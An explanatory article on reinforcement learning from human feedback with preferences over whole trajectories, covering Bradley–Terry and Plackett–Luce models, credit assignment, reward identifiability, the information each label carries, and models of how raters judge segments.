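# Learning from preferences over whole trajectories: active selection, best-policy identification and label efficiency in RLHF

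## What is a trajectory preference, and how does it differ from a comparison of two responses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that gives each action a number, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that formula, but people can often still recognise good behaviour. RLHF therefore uses their answers to simple questions, usually "which of these two is better?"

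In chatbot training, a rater usually compares two single replies to the same message and picks one, which is called a response comparison. In a trajectory preference, the rater compares two complete courses of behaviour, such as two whole conversations or two whole robot runs, and picks the better one overall without scoring the individual steps.

### An assistant that can answer or ask

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "My spreadsheet formula gives an error, how do I fix it?", but leaves out the formula. The assistant can list the common causes at once or ask to see the formula. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) say that a chatbot should usually answer a query directly, but that asking a question may serve the user better when the chatbot has too little information.

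In reinforcement learning terms, the state is everything in the conversation so far, and the action is the assistant's next message. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the environment (here the user) responds, which creates a new state. A conversation is an episode, and the horizon, written $H$, is the number of steps in it, so a conversation in which the assistant speaks three times has $H = 3$. The trajectory is the full record of states and actions, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the sum of the rewards along a trajectory its return. The aim of reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

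Two trajectories could start from the spreadsheet question. In conversation A, the assistant asks for the formula, the user pastes it, and the assistant points out a missing bracket. The user thanks the assistant, which then explains how to avoid the mistake in future. In conversation B, the assistant lists five common causes, and the user says none of them applies. The assistant asks for the formula and finds the missing bracket in its third and last message.

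### From two replies to a trained policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It starts with a model already trained to predict text and then fine-tuned on good answers written by people. The developers sample two replies to a prompt $x$, and a rater marks the better one. In one example from the PRISM dataset, the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the rater prefers the second.

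From a collection of such labels the developers fit a reward model $r(x, y)$, a function that assigns a number to a reply $y$. It is often a pretrained language model whose output layer they have swapped for one that returns a single score. They then adjust the policy, meaning the language model itself, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

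The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the fine-tuned model that training started from. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, training can push the policy towards replies that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. In this basic version, the rater finishes work before policy optimisation begins.

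The step from labels to numbers needs an assumption about how raters choose. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "the rater prefers", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two replies with equal reward each win half the time. A reply with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time, and one with a three-point lead about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the function $r$ that makes the raters' labels most probable, by maximising the sum of $\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over all pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. As Liu and colleagues point out, only differences in reward matter. Adding five points to every reply's reward changes no probability, so the labels cannot determine where zero lies.

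For two trajectories the formula keeps its shape, and a sum over steps takes the place of the single score:

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^1, a_h^1) - \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^2, a_h^2)\right).$$

The two formulas can disagree about the spreadsheet conversation. Suppose the three messages of conversation A, which opens with the clarifying question, are worth 0.2, 2.0 and 0.8, a total of 3.0, and those of conversation B are worth 1.0, −0.2 and 1.2, a total of 2.0. A rater who sees only the two opening messages, and judges them by these values, picks the clarifying question with probability $\sigma(0.2 - 1.0)$, about 31%. A rater who sees both conversations to the end prefers A with probability $\sigma(3.0 - 2.0)$, about 73%, even though the same reward function generates both labels. Lang and colleagues conclude that a rater can hardly judge the opening message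 without seeing how the user reacts and what the assistant does next.

The trajectory formula assumes a logistic link between reward and choice, and it assumes that a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) keeps the logistic link but drops the sum. It scores each trajectory from features of the whole, and the score need not split into contributions from single steps. The best action may then depend on the entire history and not only on the current state. In a conversation, dropping the sum changes little in principle, because the state already holds the full transcript and the whole reward could be placed on the last message. For a robot whose state is only its position and speed, a sum of step rewards cannot capture many things a person might care about, such as whether the robot has already visited a room.

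### What is compared, in what form, and when

A designer of a feedback scheme makes three choices, and discussions of "trajectory feedback" often run them together.

One choice is what to show the rater. The smallest unit is a single action. According to the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a comparison of two actions holds only for the state in which they were available, so it is hard to use for long-term goals unless the method also works out what would follow from each action. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) studies a setting in which the learner offers a pair of options at every state it visits. Recommendation pages are a natural example, because the user's choice between two items is the feedback and the pair shown can influence what the user wants next. A segment is longer, a continuous part of a trajectory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning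 from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people video clips of one to two seconds. In chatbot training the unit is one reply. The largest unit is the whole trajectory, which for Lang and colleagues is an entire conversation.

The form of the answer also varies. A rater can score one item, choose between two, or rank several. Kaufmann and colleagues note that raters struggle to score isolated items consistently because they have no reference point, and that a ranking carries more information than a choice between two but takes more effort. Small variations are common. For example, Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, and discarded the pairs that couldn't be compared.

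Most trajectory feedback is pairwise. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* calls trajectory preferences the most common type of preference relation and writes them as one trajectory being preferred to another. The distinction is therefore between comparing pairs of trajectories and comparing pairs of something shorter, not between trajectory feedback and pairwise feedback.

Developers also choose when to ask for comparisons. They can collect them all in advance and fit a reward model once to the fixed dataset, as in the basic pipeline, or they can keep asking while the policy learns. Christiano and colleagues kept asking during learning. A person compared pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, and the reward model was trained on the answers while the policy continued training against it. They also selected the pairs, favouring those on which several copies of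 the reward model disagreed most. Asking during learning does not require such selection, since developers could instead draw pairs at random from the current policy's behaviour.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, use both timings in sequence. Their learner starts from a fixed set of trajectory comparisons and then generates a limited number of new pairs. They justify the small online part by saying that developers typically gather preferences in fixed batches and have little opportunity for interaction afterwards.

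| Setting | What the rater compares | Form | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pipeline for language models | Two replies to one prompt | Pair | Fixed dataset |
| *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* | Two actions at the current state | Pair | During learning |
| Christiano and colleagues | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | Pair, ties allowed | During learning |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Two whole trajectories | Pair | During learning |
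| Agnihotri and colleagues | Two whole trajectories | Pair | Fixed dataset, then during learning |

The table's form column hardly varies, but the other two do. A developer who moves from the first row to the last changes both what raters judge and when they judge it. If the resulting policy is better, that result alone doesn't show which change improved it.

### A single reply is already a trajectory

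A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Appending that token to the text gives the next state. A reply of 300 tokens is then a trajectory with $H = 300$, and a comparison of two replies is a trajectory preference, so the Bradley–Terry formula with its sum over steps applies.

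In practice, RLHF mixes the two descriptions. The reward model scores the finished reply as one unit. The standard training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adds that score at the last token, but estimates values and updates the policy token by token. Rafailov and colleagues find this contradictory. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead presents both framings as working conventions, and notes that the reward applies to the entire response even in the token-level version.

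The distinction between a reply and a trajectory starts to matter when something outside the model acts between the model's own actions. The probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a given trajectory is

$$P(\tau) = \rho(s_1)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H-1} P(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of opening states and the last factors describe how the environment responds. Between tokens there is no response, so each of those last factors equals one. The policy alone determines what follows the prompt, and nothing is lost by treating the complete reply as a single large action with $H = 1$.

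In the spreadsheet conversation, those factors represent the user. The assistant can ask for the formula but doesn't control whether the user pastes it, pastes the wrong cell or gives up. The value of the question depends on how users tend to react, which a learner can find out only from conversations that include reactions. Lang and colleagues distinguish their method from token-level ones because a multi-turn method has to handle text that the human writes between turns and that the policy does not control. The same holds for an assistant that uses software tools, because its action is a request to a program and the next state includes the program's output.

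### Bandits and two kinds of regret

The case $H = 1$, comparing two replies to a prompt, has its own literature, where it is called a contextual dueling bandit. A multi-armed bandit is a learning problem in which a player picks one slot machine at a time from a row and tries to win as much as possible. In a contextual bandit, the player first sees information relevant to the choice, such as the prompt. *Model-Free Preference Optimization*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Truong, defines the dueling bandit as the variant in which the player picks two machines and observes only which of them won. Comparing two trajectories extends this to problems with states, where the learner picks two policies and observes only which of the resulting trajectories the rater prefers.

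Regret measures how far a learner falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall over the whole of learning. Pacchiano and colleagues, whose learner runs two policies $\pi_t^1$ and $\pi_t^2$ in each of $T$ rounds, define it as

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( s(\pi^*) - \frac{s(\pi_t^1) + s(\pi_t^2)}{2} \right),$$

where $s(\pi)$ is the expected score of a policy. Truong counts the shortfall in chances of winning a comparison instead of in reward. Pacchiano and colleagues prove for their own setting that the two ways of counting agree up to a constant factor, provided that the features and weights behind the scores are not too large.

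Agnihotri and colleagues define simple regret as the expected difference in reward between a trajectory of the best policy and a trajectory of the one policy that the learner returns at the end, so the policies tried along the way don't count. Suppose the best assistant earns 3.0 points per conversation, and the learner tries 200 pairs of policies that average 2.5 before returning one that earns 2.9. Its cumulative regret is 100 and its simple regret is 0.1. Someone who cares only about the final policy that users will get can accept high cumulative regret, which is why minimizing each kind of regret calls for a different way of learning.

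### How the field moved from trajectories to replies

Researchers studied comparisons of longer behaviour before comparisons of chatbot replies. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern field to two 2011 papers, by Akrour and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, which independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, formalised the approach and tested it with preferences derived from trajectory utilities. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed an expert short runs of two policies from the same starting state and actively chose the queries to keep their number small. Much of the long 2017 review by Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, covers methods that learn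 a policy from pairs of trajectories without first fitting a reward function.

In the same year, Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. They asked people about short clips instead of the whole trajectories Akrour had used in papers from 2012 and 2014. They report gathering roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour with less than ten times as much human time. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback.

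Rafailov and colleagues credit Ziegler and colleagues with starting the method's spread from control problems to language models, where summarisation and instruction following soon became its main uses. The name RLHF dates from this period, though writers now apply it to the older work too. With the move to text, the unit of comparison became the single reply. Kaufmann and colleagues think the main attraction of comparing single replies is that the learner has no environment to explore, which permits simpler algorithms. This approach suited systems that answered one message at a time. In 2024 Lang and colleagues returned to comparing whole conversations, with dialogue and tool use in mind. Agnihotri and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2026, that a user's satisfaction with a language model often emerges only after several exchanges.

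## How much does one comparison of whole trajectories reveal about the reward?

A rater may spend several minutes reading two whole conversations, then answer A or B. The answer carries at most one bit of information, however long the conversations are. Ten such labels have 1,024 possible outcomes, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 candidate reward functions. In practice they distinguish far fewer, because labels are noisy. When two trajectories have nearly equal reward, even someone who knew the exact reward function could not predict which one the rater would pick.

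### What cancels in a comparison

It is easiest to see what that bit reveals when the reward is a weighted sum of features, numbers that describe a step. One feature of an assistant's message might be its length, and another might be 1 if the message contains an apology and 0 otherwise. The reward of a step is then $r(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists the known features and $w$ the unknown weights. For a language model, the features usually come from the network's internal representation of the text. According to Liu and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that list has 4,096 numbers for Meta's LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for OpenAI's GPT-3.

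Adding up the features along a trajectory gives $\Phi(\tau) = \sum_{h} \phi(s_h, a_h)$, and the Bradley–Terry formula for trajectories becomes

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sigma(w^\top z), \qquad z = \Phi(\tau^1) - \Phi(\tau^2).$$

The label depends on the two trajectories only through $z$, the difference between their summed feature vectors. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses this form to estimate the weights from trajectory comparisons.

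Whatever contributes equally to both sums cancels. If both conversations open with the same greeting, the label contains no evidence about greetings. If each conversation includes one apology, the apologies also cancel, even if one comes at the start and the other at the end, unless some feature records the position. Zhu and colleagues give an example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so comparing these two actions reveals nothing about the first weight, however many times a rater does it.

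### Which step decided the label?

When a rater prefers one conversation to another, the label does not identify the message that made the difference. Finding that message is the credit-assignment problem, which *Stop Summation* (2025), following Marvin Minsky, defines as dividing the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it.

In the spreadsheet example, conversation A earned 3.0 points in total and conversation B earned 2.0, so the rater preferred A with probability 73%. The totals and the probability would be the same if A's messages were worth 1.0 each and B's were worth 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. But A's opening clarifying question is worth 0.8 points less than B's opening list of causes under the original rewards and 0.5 points more under the new ones. An algorithm that improves the policy one message at a time needs the correct set of rewards, which can't be determined from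 this label.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that most methods make the problem worse by fitting the learned function to sums over segments, then querying it on single steps during policy training, where the labels never constrained it directly. When they queried the same function on whole segments instead, its predictions improved substantially. Their own method therefore weights whole segments when it updates the policy, and it outperformed the alternatives on simulated robot tasks. A program with access to expert measures such as the true reward generated the labels, so the result concerns only credit assignment, not the mistakes of human raters.

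Preference labels can leave the rewards for individual steps undetermined. On a simulated box-closing task, *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a standard reward model gave almost the same reward to every step within a segment. Such a model can rank segments correctly and still give the policy very little guidance about which action to change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which collects preferences over full trajectories, suggests that credit assignment caused the noise in its results, but does not test this separately.

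### What remains unknown after unlimited comparisons

More data removes some of this ambiguity. If clarifying questions appear in many conversations and different messages follow them each time, only some ways of dividing the credit will fit all the labels. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what remains unknown about the reward after infinitely many comparisons of complete trajectories by a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model.

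Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons determine the reward function except for two kinds of change. The first is any change to the reward for a transition that cannot occur from the starting states. The second is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Psi(s)$ to every state and adds $\gamma\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Along a trajectory these additions cancel, leaving only the number for the starting state. They require that number to be the same for all starting states, so every trajectory's total shifts by the same amount and no preference changes.

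The spreadsheet conversations show how this works without discounting. Let $\Psi$ be 1 from when the user pastes the formula until the conversation ends, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the message that obtains the formula rises by 1, and the reward for the last message falls by 1. Conversation A's rewards change from 0.2, 2.0 and 0.8 to 1.2, 2.0 and −0.2, and conversation B's from 1.0, −0.2 and 1.2 to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The totals are still 3.0 and 2.0, so no number of whole-conversation labels can distinguish the two sets of rewards.

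This ambiguity does little harm to someone who only wants a good policy. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, a result Skalse and colleagues take from Ng and colleagues (1999). The unreachable transitions matter only if the policy later runs in an environment where it can reach them, and the labels offer no guidance there. If both trajectories in every pair start from the same state, as Zhu and colleagues assume, the restriction on starting states no longer applies either. Each prompt's rewards can then all be shifted by an arbitrary constant specific to that prompt, so the learned rewards do not show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

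Comparisons of shorter fragments can reveal more about the reward than comparisons of whole trajectories. Skalse and colleagues show that if the rater compares fragments of every length, only the rewards of impossible transitions stay undetermined. But this result depends on asking the rater a very wide range of questions, including whether a single step is better than an empty fragment.

Noise in the labels helps reveal how much better one trajectory is than another. A rater who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the trajectories, so doubling every reward would leave the answers unchanged. With Bradley–Terry noise, the size of the gap can be inferred from how often raters prefer one trajectory, and a 73% preference means a lead of one point. The size of the gaps matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a policy can secure a middling outcome or take an even gamble between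 the best outcome and the worst. If the best is worth 3 and the worst 0, the safe choice is better when the middling outcome is worth 2, but the gamble is better when it is worth 1, although the order is the same. Skalse and colleagues caution that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If real raters make mistakes in some other pattern, the learned sizes may be wrong even when the order is right.

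### The information in one label

Real datasets are finite, so it also matters how quickly estimates of the weights improve as labels are added. The usual measure is Fisher information, which describes how sharply the probability of the data responds to a small change in an unknown weight. If each of $n$ labels carries information $I$ about a single weight, the standard error of the estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{nI}$, so quadrupling the information per label reduces the error as much as collecting four times as many labels.

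For one comparison, let $y = 1$ if the rater picks $\tau^1$ and $y = 0$ otherwise, and let $p = \sigma(w^\top z)$. The log-probability of the label is

$$\ell(w) = y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the gradient of $\ell$ with respect to the weights simplifies to $(y - p)\,z$. Fisher information is the expected product of this gradient with its own transpose:

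$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big]\, z z^\top = p(1-p)\, z z^\top.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. It peaks at 0.25 when the rater is equally likely to pick either trajectory, and it approaches zero when the outcome is nearly certain. The outer product $zz^\top$ describes how much the trajectories differ and in which features, and doubling the difference quadruples the outer product.

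The information matrices of independent labels can be summed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses the summed matrix to bound the error in the predicted reward gap for any new pair. Rules for choosing the next comparison often start from this matrix.

### How length changes the value of a label

A longer trajectory can make $z$ larger, but it can also push $p$ towards 0 or 1. For example, if the reward has one unknown weight with true value 0.5, and two trajectories differ by one unit of the feature in the same direction at every step, then $z = H$, the reward gap is $0.5H$, and the information is $H^2 p(1-p)$.

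| Steps $H$ | Reward gap | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Information | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.235 | 0.24 | about 430 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.070 | 1.75 | about 57 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.66 | about 150 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.02 | about 5,500 |

One five-step label gives about as much information as seven one-step labels. A ten-step label gives about three times as much as a one-step label. A twenty-step label gives less than a tenth as much, because at that length the rater almost always picks the better trajectory and would do so just as reliably if the weight were 0.4 or 0.6. The information peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the rater picks the better trajectory 92% of the time, so five steps is close to the best length in this example.

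The figure of 5,500 labels is, if anything, too low. With twenty-step trajectories, the rater picks the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons, so there is a 78% chance that all 5,500 labels would favour the better trajectory. The best-fitting weight would then be infinite, because a larger weight always makes unanimous labels more probable. Limiting the size of the weights prevents an infinite estimate. Zhu and colleagues search only within a fixed limit, and Pacchiano and colleagues move any estimate that exceeds their limit back inside it.

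Length reduces the information this much only because the same advantage repeats at every step. Suppose one trajectory is better by one unit at twelve of the twenty steps and worse by one unit at the other eight. The net difference is four units, and the information is $16 \times 0.105 = 1.68$, nearly as much as the five-step label provides. If the steps split ten and ten, the differences cancel and $z$ is zero. The label then carries no information about the weight, even though the rater is guessing and $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum.

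### One label, one direction

The example assumes that a single weight governs every step. Suppose instead that each of the five steps has its own unknown weight, and that all five happen to equal 0.5. The rater compares the same two trajectories and gives each answer with the same probability as before, but the difference vector is now $z = (1,1,1,1,1)$. The information is a five-by-five matrix with 0.07 in every cell.

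This matrix shows that the label provides information only about the sum of the five weights. Raising the first weight by one and lowering the second by one leaves the probability of the label unchanged, so the label gives no information about that change. Repeating the comparison adds information about the sum but not about how it divides between the steps. The matrix has rank one because the label is informative about only one of the five independent directions in which the weights could vary. For a unit change in the weights along that direction, the information is 0.35.

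Five labels, each on a pair that differs at only one step, would give information of about 0.24 in each of the five directions. The single five-step label therefore gives more information about the overall sum than all five short labels together, but none about the other four directions. The long comparison can help a developer who believes that the same weights apply throughout, but learning which step matters takes at least five comparisons, on pairs that differ in varied ways. A linear reward model on 4,096 features needs thousands of comparisons before the labels alone constrain every direction that affects preferences.

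### Saturation in theoretical guarantees

Statisticians call a response saturated when it has moved so close to its limit that further changes in the input barely register, as with the twenty-step label. In guarantees on how fast an algorithm learns, saturation appears as a constant. Pacchiano and colleagues define $\kappa$ as the largest value that $1/\sigma'$ can take over the permitted features and weights. Since $\sigma' = p(1-p)$, this is the inverse of the label variance in the most lopsided comparison the model permits. For a reward gap of $g$ it equals

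$$2 + e^{g} + e^{-g},$$

which is about 4 at a gap of 0.5, 14 at 2.5, 150 at 5 and 22,000 at 10. If each step can add a fixed amount to the gap, the largest gap grows in proportion to $H$ and the constant grows exponentially with it. Pacchiano and colleagues include $\kappa$ in the leading term of their regret bound, $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ for $d$ features and $T$ rounds when the learner does not know the environment. Their headline results treat it as a constant and omit it, which makes the cost of a long horizon look much milder than it may be.

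Zhu and colleagues use the inverse of this quantity, $\gamma$, and their bound on the estimation error is proportional to $1/\gamma$. Keeping the bound fixed therefore requires a number of labels proportional to $1/\gamma^2$. The formula for $\gamma$ in their trajectory result lacks the growing exponential that appears in their one-step result. This looks like a slip, because they say the trajectory result reduces to the one-step result at $H = 1$, which is true only if that term is restored.

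Such bounds treat every comparison as if it had the largest possible reward gap, so they can be far too pessimistic for a dataset of trajectories with similar rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that the exponential dependence is a real weakness of earlier algorithms and not just the result of loose proofs. Converting an error in a predicted preference into an error in reward requires dividing by the slope of the logistic function, which is close to zero when the reward gap is large.

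Suppose two good replies have rewards of 6 and 8, and the rater compares each of them with a poor reply worth 0. They win 99.8% and 99.97% of the time, and it would take thousands of labels to tell those rates apart. If the rater compares the two good replies directly, the better one wins 88% of the time. Chen and colleagues point out that several earlier methods take one reply in each pair from a fixed, weaker model, which makes the comparisons uninformative in this way as the policy improves. Their algorithm periodically replaces the weaker model, so the number of labels needed grows polynomially with the reward range instead of exponentially. They study single replies, but the same problem arises sooner with trajectories, because their rewards add up over many steps.

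### Ranking several trajectories at once

A rater could also put $K$ trajectories in order. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best trajectory, then the best of those remaining, and so on. If $R(\tau)$ is the summed reward of a trajectory and $\tau^{(1)}$ is the one ranked first, then

$$P\big(\tau^{(1)} \succ \cdots \succ \tau^{(K)}\big) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp R(\tau^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp R(\tau^{(j)})}.$$

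When $K = 2$, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applies the formula to trajectory segments, which a vision-language model ranks.

Four trajectories have 24 possible orders, so a ranking of four carries at most 4.6 bits. It also implies the results of six pairwise comparisons, but these are not six independent labels, because placing A above B and B above C already determines the result for A and C. When the four trajectories have equal reward, the Fisher information in one ranking equals that of about 3.8 separately collected pairwise labels spread evenly over the six pairs. For seven trajectories, where a ranking implies 21 pairwise results, the figure is about 8.8. A ranking of $K$ trajectories also covers more directions than a single pairwise comparison, up to $K-1$, because $K$ trajectories have at most $K-1$ independent differences.

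Zhu and colleagues compare two ways to fit a reward model to rankings. The first maximises the probability of the full rankings under Plackett–Luce. The second, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, splits each ranking of $K$ items into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treats every pair as a separate Bradley–Terry label. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true weights, and that the full-ranking estimate has the smaller variance when the dataset is large. Splitting weights the data less efficiently because it treats the pairs as independent evidence, even though some of them follow from others in the same ranking.

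Their guarantees for finite datasets, however, appear to favor splitting, because the bound for the full-ranking method has an extra factor of $K^4$ under the square root. Zhu and colleagues think this factor reflects a loose proof and not a real disadvantage, and their simulation supports them. They generated random features and weights in three dimensions, with rankings of four and of nine items and between 10 and 500 samples. As the number of samples grew, the full-ranking method had the lower error, and the gap was larger with nine items. The simulated rankings presumably followed Plackett–Luce exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods compare when people rank inconsistently.

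Human attention limits how large $K$ can be. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask for preferences among no more than seven options, and Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, study how to learn about a large collection from rankings of small, well-chosen subsets. The limit is probably lower for whole trajectories than for short replies, since a rater who ranks seven long conversations has to remember all seven. Even so, ranking four conversations requires reading only those four, while comparing four separate pairs with no conversation in common requires reading eight.

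## When is it better to judge a whole trajectory than its parts?

Suppose an assistant has two turns to help a user and can open with either a clarifying question or an instant answer. The question has an immediate appeal of −1, because it makes the user wait, but it leads to a second turn worth 3. The instant answer has an immediate appeal of 1 and leads to a second turn worth 0. The conversation that opens with the question is therefore worth 2 in total, while the one that opens with the instant answer is worth 1.

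A Bradley–Terry rater who judges the first turn alone, by its immediate appeal, prefers the question with probability $\sigma(-1-1) = 0.12$. A rater who judges the whole conversation prefers the question with probability $\sigma(2-1) = 0.73$. More first-turn labels would only make the learner more confident that the instant answer is better.

### A rater who looks ahead

The difference between 0.12 and 0.73 depends on the rater ignoring the second turn when shown only the question. A rater who has seen many such conversations may instead expect the second turn to be worth 3 and score the question at −1 + 3 = 2. This rater prefers the question with probability 0.73, the same as a rater who read the whole conversation.

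*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model of such raters that Marklund and Van Roy introduced in 2024. The rater gives a partial trajectory $h$ the score

$$G(h) = R(h) + V(h),$$

where $R(h)$ is the reward collected so far and $V(h)$ is the reward that the rater expects to follow from the state in which $h$ stops. The rater then prefers $h$ to another partial trajectory $h'$ with probability $\sigma(G(h) - G(h'))$. When both trajectories are complete, nothing follows and the $V$ terms vanish. Showing the whole trajectory therefore spares the rater a prediction, and it helps most where that prediction is difficult.

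In the two-turn example, the rater could mispredict the user. A rater who thinks that only half of users will reply to the question expects a second turn worth 1.5, and prefers the question with probability $\sigma(0.5 - 1) = 0.38$. The rater also has to predict the assistant. The current assistant may use the user's reply poorly, making its second turn worth only 1. A rater who foresees this will correctly prefer the instant answer for that assistant. But after more training the assistant may handle the reply well, and the old label would then favour the worse response. A judgement of a completed conversation doesn't go out of date in this way, because it concerns events that have already happened.

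However, ratings of completed conversations depend partly on luck. Suppose one user in five gives up when asked a question, so the second turn is worth 0. Asking is still better on average, with a total of 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 against 1 for the instant answer. But a rater who reads a conversation in which the user gave up sees a total of −1 and prefers the instant answer 88% of the time. The learner needs enough conversations for such cases to average out.

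### Do people judge the outcome or the decision?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two accounts of what people do when they watch a segment of a trajectory. Most methods assume that people add up the rewards inside the segment, which gives the partial return. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge how far the segment departs from the best possible behaviour. They call this quantity regret, and here it belongs to a piece of behaviour and not to a learning algorithm. If the environment involves no chance, the regret of a segment that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_k$ is

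$$V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V^*(s_k)\right),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the reward that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards.

The partial-return and regret models predict different preferences when an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. If one segment shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it, both have a partial return of −2, so a rater who adds up rewards is indifferent. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives the segment moving away a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. The segment moving towards the goal has a regret of 0, so a rater who follows the regret model picks it 98% of the time.

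To find out which account fits real people, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van gains 50 points at its destination, loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and usually loses a point or two for each move. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules by playing, with the rewards shown as dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing anyone who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

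They scored each model by its average log loss on labels it had not been fitted to, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer people chose. Regret fits better than partial return, though both leave much unexplained. Some of that is unavoidable, because people could mark two segments as equal and no model can score below 0.69 on those pairs. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to favour the segment that left the van better placed, so they considered more than the rewards inside the segment.

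The choice of model mattered most when labels were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the other model did, but with about 180 or more, both always did. These results come from one small game whose rewards the researchers had taught to the participants, so they are weak evidence about how people judge a long conversation.

For whole trajectories, the two accounts often coincide. Knox and colleagues note that they give the same probabilities when both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* simulates preferences over full trajectories for a similar reason. Labelling short segments by their summed reward doesn't match human judgements, but summed reward is a more defensible substitute for those judgements when the trajectory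 is complete.

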